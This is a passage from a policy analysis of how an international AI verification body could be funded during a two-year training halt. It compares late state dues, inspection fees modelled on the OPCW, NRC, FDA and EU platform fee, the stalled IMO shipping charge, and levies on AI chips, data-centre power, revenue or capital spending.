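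A reserve fund works well when a member such as China pays late, because the late payment eventually refills it. It helps much less when a member never pays, because nothing replaces the money spent. Members also have to fill the reserve in the first place. If they did so on the UN scale, the United States would owe 22 per cent of it, so a reserve meant to cover American arrears would itself depend partly on American payments.

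Emergency gifts have the same weakness, since the United States has long been one of the IAEA's major voluntary donors. Grossi got the agency through a month in 2023 with help approved by a country that was probably among those that owed it the most. He described "the major donors" as in arrears.

Voluntary contributions can also stop faster than dues. The US State Department had $437 million for voluntary contributions to international organisations in fiscal 2025. It committed none of the money, and Congress rescinded all of it in July 2025, according to the Center for Global Development.

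Some organisations charge interest instead. At the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, late dues bear interest at 3 per cent a year from the start of the fourth month and 6 per cent from the start of the seventh, according to ITU (2026). If an AI body copied this rule and the United States paid nothing for a year, it would owe 4.1 million dollars in interest on its dues of 110 million. That might get a careless finance ministry to pay sooner, but a president who was withholding the money on purpose would let the interest add to the debt. The ITU's own members had run up 2.3 million Swiss francs of interest on arrears by the end of 2025.

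### Giving back money that never arrived

The UN found that its own accounting rules made arrears worse. These rules, which date from its founding, required it to credit unspent budget against members' next bills, even when the budget was unspent only because dues had not arrived.

Suppose the UN bills its members 100 dollars, receives 80 and spends 80. The old rules treated the missing 20 as a saving and deducted it from the next bills, so the UN could collect at most 80 the following year. If members did not pay a fifth of that either, it would have 64 to run a programme they had budgeted at 100. In May 2026 the UN's senior management official, Catherine Pollard, warned that it would have to give back about 1.3 billion dollars in this way in 2027.

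On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule on a four-year trial basis, according to UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The UN now returns unspent money only if it has the cash. In the example, members would get no credit, and the UN could again bill 100 and collect 80.

The UN's new rule is the most useful of the recent defences because it costs nobody anything and stops one year's arrears from shrinking the next year's income. But it brings in no new money. Two days after the vote, officials were still warning that the UN could run out of money by the end of August (Louis, 2026, *UN risks going broke by August end*). An AI body could adopt the rule from its first day, and would need to, because slow suppliers and unfilled engineering posts would probably leave it with unspent money in its first year.

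### The reference budget without American dues

The effect of withheld dues on a new body depends on when the money arrives. An AI body that bills its members on the UN scale and spends an annual budget of 500 million dollars evenly would spend about 42 million a month. This example assumes that every member except the United States and China pays on 1 January, which is generous because the UN had collected only about half of its 2026 dues by the end of April.

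| Source of cash | Amount, in millions of dollars | Money lasts until about |
|---|---|---|
| All other members, on 1 January | 290 | End of July |
| China, in August | 100 | 11 October |
| Reserve of one-twelfth of the budget | 42 | 10 November |
| Still missing for the rest of the year | 68 | |

Money would be tighter in practice, because equipment and research make the first year the most expensive. The body would also need its reserve for the few days between the end of July and China's payment.

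If large payers withheld their dues, the verification body would presumably keep its inspectors and buy less equipment. If the United States paid nothing in either year, the body would lose 220 million dollars. Taking all of that from the 388 million set aside for taps between pods would cut the number of chips with such taps from 4.2 million to 1.8 million. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so many of the missing taps would be at American sites. By withholding its dues, the United States would get lighter monitoring of its own companies, and China would have a reason to stop paying too.

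## Charging the inspected in arms control and regulation

When a government withholds its dues, an inspectorate can do little but wait. Some bodies avoid this problem by charging those they inspect, such as states with chemical weapons, nuclear reactor owners and websites. Companies tend to pay these charges on time, especially when the regulator controls something they need, but they also challenge them in court. Critics add that inspectors will be lenient with those who fund them.

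| Charge | Who pays | What sets the bill | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States with chemical weapons | Cost of inspecting their stocks | A minor part of the OPCW's budget |
| Iraqi oil account, 1996–2003 | Iraq | 0.8% of oil sales | $80 million a year |
| Oil pollution funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | Tonnes received | Varies with the cost of spills |
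| US nuclear fees | Reactor owners and other licence holders | Annual fee plus hourly charges | Over $800 million a year |
| US drug fees | Drug companies | Applications and products on sale | Over $1 billion a year |
| EU platform fee | The largest online platforms | Number of users, capped by profit | €54.8 million charged in 2025 |

### States that pay for their own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy any chemical weapons they hold. Under paragraph 16 of the OPCW's *Article IV*, a state with such weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays for the inspectors who check the storage and destruction, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. The OPCW invoices the state for what the inspections cost, so no rate has to be set.

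States were slow to pay at first. In 2002 the US Congress's audit office found that the OPCW had counted on reimbursements that arrived late, which helped push it into deficit and forced it to cut inspections. Even when states paid promptly, most of the OPCW's money came from ordinary dues. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* put the regular budget for 2021, financed mainly by those dues, at $86.8 million. The United States, the last member with declared stocks, finished destroying them in 2023, according to the OPCW (2024). Reimbursements for monitoring that work then ended, so they could not reduce the OPCW's 2026 shortfall.

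The rule has two gaps that would matter for AI. It works only if the state can pay. Syria, which joined in 2013 during a civil war, could not, so other governments paid through trust funds and gifts in kind to remove its weapons. The rule also covers only weapons, while members share the cost of routine inspections at commercial chemical plants, whose owners are mostly doing nothing wrong. A data centre that runs chatbots looks much more like a commercial chemical plant than a store of nerve gas, so the convention is a weaker precedent for billing AI companies than it first appears.

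Charging for inspections offers a way to divide the bill between governments. In the middle case, inspections cost $192 million a year, or $480,000 per site. Suppose each government paid for the visits on its own territory and all members shared the other $308 million on the UN scale. If 72 per cent of the visits took place in the United States, in line with its share of compute, it would owe $138 million for visits and $68 million for the rest. That total of $206 million is nearly twice what it would owe if the whole bill were divided on the UN scale. China, with 10 per cent of the visits, would owe $81 million instead of $100 million.

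The United States and China might like an exception in paragraphs 13 and 16. If states already inspect each other under their own agreement, the Executive Council can limit the OPCW to additional checks, which all members pay for on the UN scale. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let the two countries inspect each other while other members helped to pay for an international body to monitor the inspections.

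Iraq had to pay for its weapons inspectors without having agreed to do so. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and Resolution 699 made it liable for the full cost. Iraq refused for years to sell oil on the UN's terms. Under Resolution 986 of 1995, which Iraq accepted in 1996, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a bank account that the UN controlled. The UN spent most of the money on food, medicine and war compensation, and set aside 0.8 per cent for the weapons inspectors.

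According to an inquiry led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil through the programme. The inspectors' share would have been about $514 million over a little more than six years. Iraq could not fall into arrears because it never held the money. It could reduce the inspectors' income only by selling less oil or by smuggling it, since smuggled oil brought them nothing. The income also did not depend on how much work the inspectors had. They left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, but the UN kept setting money aside for them. In 2007 the Security Council closed the inspectorate and gave Iraq the remaining money.

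This charge was the hardest to evade of those described here, because the UN took its share before the seller received anything. But the Security Council imposed it on a defeated country under sanctions. The United States and China can each veto Council resolutions, so both would have to agree to any such deduction from their own companies' sales.

### Importers who pay by the tonne

Companies can also owe money directly to an international body. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay the victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover the damage. They have billed companies in dozens of countries since the late 1970s, though they carry out no inspections. Under the 1992 Fund Convention, a company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year.

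The member states decide each year how much they need for claims, and the secretariat divides that amount by the tonnes of oil received. If they needed £15 million and companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the rate would be one penny a tonne, and a refinery that imported 10 million tonnes would pay £100,000. Big spills push the rate up, so importers cannot know years ahead what they will owe.

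Each government reports which companies received oil and how much. The secretariat then invoices the companies, charges interest on late payments, and can sue non-payers in national courts. Governments don't owe the money unless they volunteer to. The funds have collected nearly all they have billed.

The main weakness is that some governments send their figures years late or not at all, and the secretariat cannot bill companies it does not know about. The convention makes a state liable for any loss caused by its failure to report. Members have also agreed to withhold compensation due to public authorities in states with overdue reports, but this affects only states that have had a spill. An AI body that billed data-centre owners based on government declarations would have the same problem, and it would have nothing to withhold from a government that did not want its chips inspected.

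The convention also capped any single country's share at 27.5 per cent, because Japan imported so much oil that its companies faced an outsized share of the early bills. The cap lapsed after five years at the latest, or sooner if enough importing countries joined. An AI agreement with only a few members at the start could copy this, although a five-year cap would outlast a two-year halt.

About 120 states belong to the 1992 Fund. The United States does not, because it preferred a fund of its own, and China applies the convention only to Hong Kong. The two countries whose participation matters most to an AI halt are therefore largely outside the best working example of an international charge on companies. The system also took more than a decade to set up after the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in 1967. States adopted the first fund convention in 1971, and it took force in 1978.

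### Licence fees in the United States

National regulators can charge the companies they inspect more easily, because a company needs their permission to operate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges reactor owners a little over $300 an hour for inspecting their plants and reviewing their applications. Owners also pay an annual fee of a little over $5 million per reactor towards the costs that the NRC cannot attribute to one plant. At the hourly rate, an eight-hour day costs about $2,500, which is between the prices for a day of AI inspection in the low and middle cases.

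A 2019 law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, except for some activities that Congress excludes. The law also limits how fast the annual fee for reactors can rise. Congress approves the budget first, and the fees then repay it. Few owners refuse to pay, because they can lose their licence if they do.

Companies have sued over inspection fees. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge by Allied-Signal, a uranium processor, to a fee charged by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Allied-Signal argued that the NRC had exempted universities because they could not pass the fee on to customers, but had charged Allied-Signal, which could not do so either. The court agreed that the NRC had not justified the difference. It left the fee in force while the agency produced a better explanation, partly because striking it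 down might have forced the NRC to refund money it could never collect again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical trial data, and about $440,000 a year for each approved prescription product. These fees cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs. The FDA can collect easily because it will not accept an application until the company has paid.

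The FDA may also collect the fees only if Congress's spending on the agency stays above a minimum, which prevents legislators from replacing public funding with fees. If an AI verification body charged companies on top of collecting dues from governments, it would need a similar rule, or governments would use the charge as a reason to pay less.

### How the EU's platform fee ended up in court

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, and the companies pay for this supervision. The Commission estimates the next year's costs, divides them by the number of supervised services, and adjusts each share for the number of users. A company's fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023).

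At the end of 2025 the list had 24 services and the charge came to €54.8 million, an average of about €2.3 million each before any adjustment. A company with €10 billion of profit could owe at most €5 million, and a company with no profit would owe nothing, however many users it had. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI makes a loss, other companies will have to pay for the Commission's supervision of ChatGPT.

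Every company paid the 2025 charge by the 31 December deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). No government-funded body described so far has matched that. But the same report lists eleven court cases over the fee, six of them against the 2025 bills. Google, Amazon, Meta, TikTok, the German retailer Zalando and the adult site Stripchat all paid and then sued.

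Meta and TikTok brought the first two cases, over their bills for 2023. The Commission had relied mainly on two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, to count users, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). It had attached its counting method to each company's bill. The companies argued that the method was flawed and made their fees disproportionate. The fees were small for firms of their size. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

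On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025), the judges considered the counting method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a form of EU law that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The judges found no fault with the duty to pay. They kept the annulled bills in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to redo them.

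Although Meta and TikTok won, the Commission said the court had confirmed that its method was sound, and it did not have to repay anything for the time being, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). Brandstätter and Bertuzzi's *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Commission had given work on a new counting method lower priority. At the end of March both judgments were still under appeal, so the 12 months had not begun.

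The judgment came 22 months after the bills, almost the length of a two-year halt in AI training. If companies had to pay a charge on AI before contesting it, they probably could not use the courts to stop it from raising money in that time, though they could still win refunds later. To lower the risk of refunds, governments should write the method of counting chips into the agreement, or into the law that sets the charge, instead of leaving it to whoever sends the bills.

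The Commission also overcharged for its work in 2025, collecting €58.2 million and spending €42.6 million, mainly because it hired later than planned and spent less than expected on outside help. It will take the surplus, 27 per cent of the amount collected, into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. An AI body would find hiring at least as hard. If it copied this rule, companies that overpaid in the first year of a halt would see the benefit in the third, after the halt had ended.

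### Whether paying buys leniency

Drug regulation provides the most evidence on whether fees make a regulator more lenient. Under the fee law, drug companies paid and the FDA promised in return to finish most reviews by a deadline. Congress renews the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews.

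Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers had to correct some of it but stood by the direction of the result.

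The wider evidence is less alarming. The US Congress's audit office found that companies withdrew 3.1 per cent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees for safety reasons, and 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to prove much. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker approval saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. The fees may well have made the FDA hurry, but quicker approval may have been good for patients overall.

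A drug that arrives a year early helps people who are ill now, but an inspector who clears a data centre too quickly helps only its owner. The drug evidence is therefore more worrying for AI than the totals suggest, because the harm from faster review would carry over to AI inspection and most of the benefit would not.

Fees had little to do with the best-known American case of leniency towards a nuclear plant. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner money.

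The case is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems. The industry paid for nearly all of the NRC's budget at the time, but the NRC would have collected the same annual fee from a reactor that was shut for six weeks. Its staff were worried about the owner's income, not their own. A taxpayer-funded regulator that dealt with the same few companies every day could have made the same mistake. More recent pressure on the NRC has come from President Trump, who ordered it in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners the next month.

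Iraq is an unusual case, but it supports the same conclusion. Iraqi oil revenue paid for the inspections, and nobody accused the inspectors of being soft on Iraq. The complaint about the first inspectorate, UNSCOM, was that some of its staff were too close to American intelligence. Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its experts and kept paying their salaries. Its successor, UNMOVIC, used the oil money to hire its inspectors as UN employees, so in this case charging the inspected state made the inspectors more independent.

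The risk seems to depend on how much control payers get. Drug companies negotiate the terms every five years, while reactor owners and platforms do not, and Iraq had no say at all. By this measure, ordinary dues from countries are riskier than a charge on companies, because the largest payer is also the country with the most data centres to inspect, and it can refuse to pay without losing a licence.

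A few design choices would reduce the danger:

- The agreement could fix the rate, or a formula for it, for the whole halt, so that companies had nothing to negotiate. The drawback is that a fixed rate cannot rise if the taps cost more than planned.
- Another body, such as a national tax office, could collect the money. The FDA, the NRC and the European Commission all send their own bills, so they all have to argue with the companies they supervise about money.
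- Payers should have no vote on the budget. Congress sets the NRC's budget, but the European Commission estimates its own costs, which protects it from the platforms and leaves it with little reason to be thrifty.
- A flat annual fee is safer than a charge for each visit. At $80,000 a visit in the middle case, a small operator would have a reason to argue for fewer visits, and inspectors might feel they had to justify each one.

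However the fees were designed, charges on AI companies would depend on a few payers. The NRC charges dozens of reactor owners and the EU charges a long list of platforms, but a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips. If one of them failed or moved its chips, the others' fees would rise noticeably.

### The shipping charge that states could not agree on

Every charge now in force on companies comes from a single government, the EU, or a convention that the United States and mainland China do not apply. The IMO, the UN's shipping body, has spent the past two years trying to agree on a charge that would cover nearly everyone.

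In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization's environment committee approved a plan to cut emissions from ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce 85 per cent of the carbon dioxide from international shipping, according to the IMO (2025). A ship that missed its target for cleaner fuel would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a new fund for clean technology and for poorer countries. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* gives the price as $100 or $380 a tonne of emissions, depending on how far the ship missed its target, and the expected revenue as $11 billion to $13 billion a year.

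The United States walked out midway through the talks on carbon pricing for shipping and called a carbon price "blatantly unfair", according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025). University College London (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia demanded a vote and lost it 63 to 16.

The charge needed a second vote to become law, but in October 2025 members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to DieselNet's *IMO's MEPC adjourns discussion on net-zero shipping for one year* (2025). Saudi Arabia proposed the delay, and its supporters included some countries that had backed the plan in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

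The year ran out on 4 December 2026 without a vote. Most countries still backed the main design, including the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States led the opposition. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) relays a report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the charge. Several delegations had argued that compulsory payments do not belong in the shipping treaty, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

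Two weeks of talks produced a three-page outline. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that members will negotiate a new legal text from April 2027 and that ships would start to comply in 2030 at the earliest. That is almost five years after the first vote. Even under the original plan, the rules would have taken effect 16 months after adoption, which is two-thirds of a two-year training halt.

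The outline also weakens the charge by letting payers decide where their money goes, which matters for the risk of capture. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The AI equivalent would be to let a company spend its share on monitoring equipment of its own choice in its own buildings, which no rival government should accept.

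In some respects, a shipping charge is harder to get agreed than a charge for AI verification. The shipping charge was expected to raise 22 to 26 times the reference budget, and much of that money would have gone from shipowners to poorer countries. The United States also rejected the charge's purpose. If it had joined a halt, however, it would want somebody to inspect Chinese data centres, so it might be more receptive to a charge that paid for those inspections.

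But the objections to compulsory payments into an international fund had nothing to do with the amount, so a smaller charge would face them too. Governments that want companies to help pay for a two-year halt would do better to have each state collect the money under its own law and pass it on. The EU's fee shows that companies pay promptly when charged this way. However, the money would first go to a treasury, which may again decide not to send it.

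## A levy on AI chips, data centres or revenue

A levy of less than 0.1 per cent on the capital spending of four AI companies would pay for the whole $500 million reference budget. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). These plans add up to $740 billion, and $500 million is 0.07 per cent of that. The middle case in the earlier cost estimate would need a levy of 0.17 per cent, and the high case 4.2 per cent.

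Deciding what to charge for is harder. A levy on chip sales, installed chips, data-centre power, AI revenue or capital spending (what companies spend on buildings and equipment) could raise the money today, but a training halt would shrink some of these much faster than others.

### The rate each base would need

| Levy base | Size | Rate that raises $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 0.07% |
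| Nvidia's data-centre sales, at the latest quarterly pace | $430 billion a year | 0.12% |
| Chips installed worldwide, middle case | 20 million | $25 per chip |
| Power drawn by large US data centres | 20 gigawatts | $25 per kilowatt |
| AI revenue, illustrative | $100 billion a year | 0.5% |

The sales figure comes from Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It leaves out other chipmakers, so a levy on the whole industry could have a slightly lower rate.

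The middle case assumes 20 million installed chips, but spending records suggest the true number could be higher. The same four companies have spent over $2 trillion on buildings and equipment since they were founded, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At the cost per chip of xAI's Colossus 1 site, that would buy 43 million chips, and the charge would fall to about $12 each. But the total includes years of spending before the AI boom, so it overstates how many chips these companies own.

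The power figure comes from a bill in the US Congress. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Representative Andrea Salinas proposes a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 20 gigawatts. Funding the reference budget would take a tax of 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour. Charged on capacity instead, the tax would be at most $25 per kilowatt a year, because a data centre's capacity is at least as large as its average use. The owner of an H100, which draws 0.7 kilowatts, would pay about $17 a year.

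The revenue figure is a round, illustrative number. Total AI revenue is hard to calculate because companies such as Google and Microsoft sell AI inside other products. If that revenue were $200 billion, the levy rate would be 0.25 per cent.

### Who reports the figures, and how to dodge the charge

Chipmakers report their sales to shareholders every quarter. Nvidia published its latest results 23 days after the quarter ended, so a tax office could send a bill within a month. But a levy on sales would miss chips that companies make for their own use, as Google does for its data centres. A chipmaker could also cut its bill by selling chips cheaply and charging more for software. A fixed fee on each chip that leaves a packaging plant would avoid both problems. Epoch AI already uses the plants' customs records to estimate where chips go.

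A levy on installed chips would require data-centre owners to report their chips, and inspectors would check those declarations anyway. Owners would probably argue more about which chips count, since some are broken, some are in storage, and the agreement might require owners to switch others off. The simplest rule would be to charge for all of them, because inspectors have to check the idle ones too.

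Electricity is the easiest base to measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that utilities already record how much each customer uses. Separating the electricity used for AI from the rest is much harder. The paper asks, for example, whether the electricity behind a search engine counts if the results later help to train a model. Companies could also avoid the levy by generating their own power, which the utility would not meter, or by splitting a site into buildings below the threshold.

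AI revenue appears in company accounts, but a company can avoid a levy on it by describing a subscription as office software with free AI, or by recording the sale in a country with low taxes. Taxing tokens instead would require lawmakers to define a token. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin questions how anyone would identify a single one. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly shows the difficulty. It puts a price on "computational processing" and, as Leahey (2026) pointed out, defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Cankaya estimates that 10 kilobytes is about 40 tokens of a chatbot's packaged output. Producing those tokens takes far more computing than sending 10 kilobytes of a stored film.

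*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that cloud providers check the token counts of AI companies that rent their chips. The provider would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the system. This is a sensible way to catch misreporting by companies that rent chips, but Google and Microsoft both run clouds and sell AI, so they would be checking themselves.

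Listed companies also publish their capital spending. This is a crude measure of AI investment, because it covers other things too. Amazon's total, for example, presumably includes warehouses. A company could reduce its levy by renting data centres instead of building them, although accounting rules treat some long leases as capital spending.

### What a halt does to each base

Chip sales would probably fall furthest. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, and during a halt they would need them only to run the models they already have. If Nvidia's data-centre sales halved to $215 billion a year, a levy of 0.12 per cent would raise $250 million, and the rate would have to double to cover the full budget.

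Sales are volatile in good years too. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in the year to October 2026. A rate set a year earlier to raise $500 million would now raise more than $1 billion.

The number of installed chips changes much more slowly than sales, because most chips installed at the start of a halt will still be there at the end. Suppose the world starts with 20 million chips, companies normally buy 10 million a year, and owners retire 4 million a year. A $50 charge on each chip sold and a $25 charge on each installed chip would then each raise $500 million in the first year. The table shows what happens if purchases fall as soon as the halt starts. The body counts installed chips at the start of each year.

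| Chips bought each year | Levy on sales, two-year total | Levy on installed chips, year 1 | Year 2 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,000 million | $500 million | $650 million | $1,150 million |
| 5 million | $500 million | $500 million | $525 million | $1,025 million |
| None | $0 | $500 million | $400 million | $900 million |

If purchases halved, the sales levy would raise half as much, but the installed-chip levy would still raise slightly more than the budget. Even if nobody bought another chip, it would raise 90 per cent of the $1 billion needed. This result depends on the assumption about retirements. If owners scrapped half their chips in the first year, the levy would raise only $250 million in the second, unless new chips replaced them.

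Revenue from a charge on power capacity would stay steady for the same reason. By contrast, if a halt cut electricity use by 30 per cent, revenue from a charge per kilowatt-hour would fall from $500 million to $350 million. Faivre and Cen describe a precedent for charging for capacity, an Ohio tariff under which large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

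AI revenue might keep growing for a while, since companies could still sell their existing models. Nobody knows how long customers would keep spending more on models that had stopped improving.

Capital spending would fall, though perhaps not at once. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026), and they could not cancel all of it quickly. But the spending on which the levy is charged can change a lot in two years. Based on Fitzgerald's figures, the four largest spenders spent about $250 billion on capital projects in 2024, when a 0.07 per cent levy would have raised only about $170 million.

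Governments could keep revenue steady by basing the levy on past spending or purchases. They could charge each company 0.07 per cent of its 2026 capital spending in each year of the halt, or a fixed sum for each chip it had bought before the halt began. Companies could not then reduce the charge by buying less. They would object that the tax was retroactive, and newcomers would pay nothing, but these faults seem tolerable for a two-year levy at this rate.

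### A handful of American companies

If the levy were charged on capital spending, Amazon would pay about $149 million a year, Alphabet $139 million, Microsoft $115 million and Meta $98 million. Adding SpaceX, which owns xAI and expected to spend up to $88 billion, would lower the rate to 0.06 per cent and cost SpaceX $53 million.

These are small bills for the companies. Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so it would earn its share back in less than eight hours. The limit on the EU's platform fee, 0.05 per cent of profit, would allow a charge to Microsoft of only $67 million. The other four companies spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026 because they are building data centres. They might use that shortfall to argue for a delay, but the levy would add less than a thousandth to what they spend.

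The reliance on a few payers is a bigger concern for the verification body. If Meta alone challenged its bill in court and stopped paying, the body would lose a fifth of its income. A levy on sales would depend almost entirely on Nvidia, which would owe about $125 million a quarter out of a quarterly profit of $65 billion.

A levy on installed chips would spread the bill more widely. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, or 56 per cent of the total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Charging every owner would reach these buyers too, but the body would have to collect from more small debtors.

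### Charging Chinese companies

A levy on Nvidia's sales would collect almost nothing from China. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from chips for Chinese data centres. Chinese companies that buy chips from domestic makers would pay only if Beijing charged those makers as well.

An installed-chip levy would cover both kinds of chip. If China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, its companies would owe about $50 million a year in total, and Alibaba and Tencent would be obvious payers. The Chinese tax authorities would have to collect it, because Beijing is unlikely to let a foreign body examine those companies' accounts. When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, the data centre's owner would owe the levy and would presumably add it to the rent.

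Beijing could refund the levy through subsidies, and American companies might complain about this, but the advantage would be worth $25 a year on a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The refunds would not affect the verification body's funding as long as Beijing sent it $50 million.

In practice, an agreement would have to set how much each government owes, and each government would decide how to raise the money from its companies. This is an assessed contribution based on compute and funded by a domestic tax. The tax may make it easier for a finance ministry to find the money.

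### Collecting the money

If the treaty body billed companies directly, as the oil pollution funds do, the money would never enter a national treasury. Each member would need a law that made the debt enforceable in its own courts, and the shipping talks showed how strongly some governments resist compulsory payments to an international fund. If the body could refuse to certify a data centre whose owner had not paid, it would have a powerful sanction, because the agreement would require uncertified chips to be switched off. Companies would pay quickly, but the inspectors would then be in disputes with them over payment.

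Faivre and Cen argue that governments could introduce an AI tax quickly because companies already know how to file taxes and governments already know how to audit them. They add that the US Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple Senate majority. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so the levy might be easier to approve than the agreement it would fund.

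Once collected, levy money in the US Treasury would face the same delays in Congress and the executive branch as dues do. Congress could avoid annual votes by writing a permanent appropriation into the levy law, but a president could still try to withhold the money.

A tax credit would let chip owners pay the verification body directly, without the money passing through the Treasury. Suppose Congress taxed each installed chip at $30 a year and cancelled the tax for any owner who showed a receipt for $25 from the body. Nearly every owner would choose to pay the body. American data centres, which hold 72 per cent of the world's 20 million chips, would send it $360 million a year. Federal unemployment tax already works in a similar way, since American employers owe less of it if they have paid into their state's fund. A government that wanted to cut off the money would have to change the law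 or leave the agreement, and either step would be public.

The credit also has weaknesses. Congress might refuse to give up the revenue, and opponents would call the receipt a foreign tax in disguise. A court challenge could take years, although companies could keep paying in the meantime, as the platforms did in the EU.

### What American lawmakers have proposed

Curl's audit fee is the closest published proposal to a levy for an international AI body. Curl suggests that member states require leading AI companies to pay the body to audit them. He estimates that about 45 companies paying about $200,000 each would raise roughly $10 million a year. He considers the price reasonable because listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with one financial reporting law.

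The fee would cover about 2 per cent of the reference budget. To cover all of it, each of the 45 companies would have to pay $11 million, and the smallest would pay the same as Microsoft. Curl meant the fee only as a supplement to dues, and it would work well as one.

Members of Congress have considered levies on a larger scale. Leddy and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describe five federal proposals from the summer and autumn of 2026. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists taxes that local, state or federal governments could adopt, including ten on data centres and two on chips. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

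| Sponsor | What the proposal would charge | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June | One payment in shares, giving the government half of each AI company with over $200 million in annual sales | Dividends to the public, education, health care and housing |
| Wyden, August | Data-centre operators' gross receipts | Help for people who lose work to AI |
| Casar, August | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | Jobs in care, building, education and research |
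| Salinas, August | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in large data centres | Public lands, housing, waste sites and infrastructure |
| Kelly, September | Digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Worker programmes and unemployment benefits |

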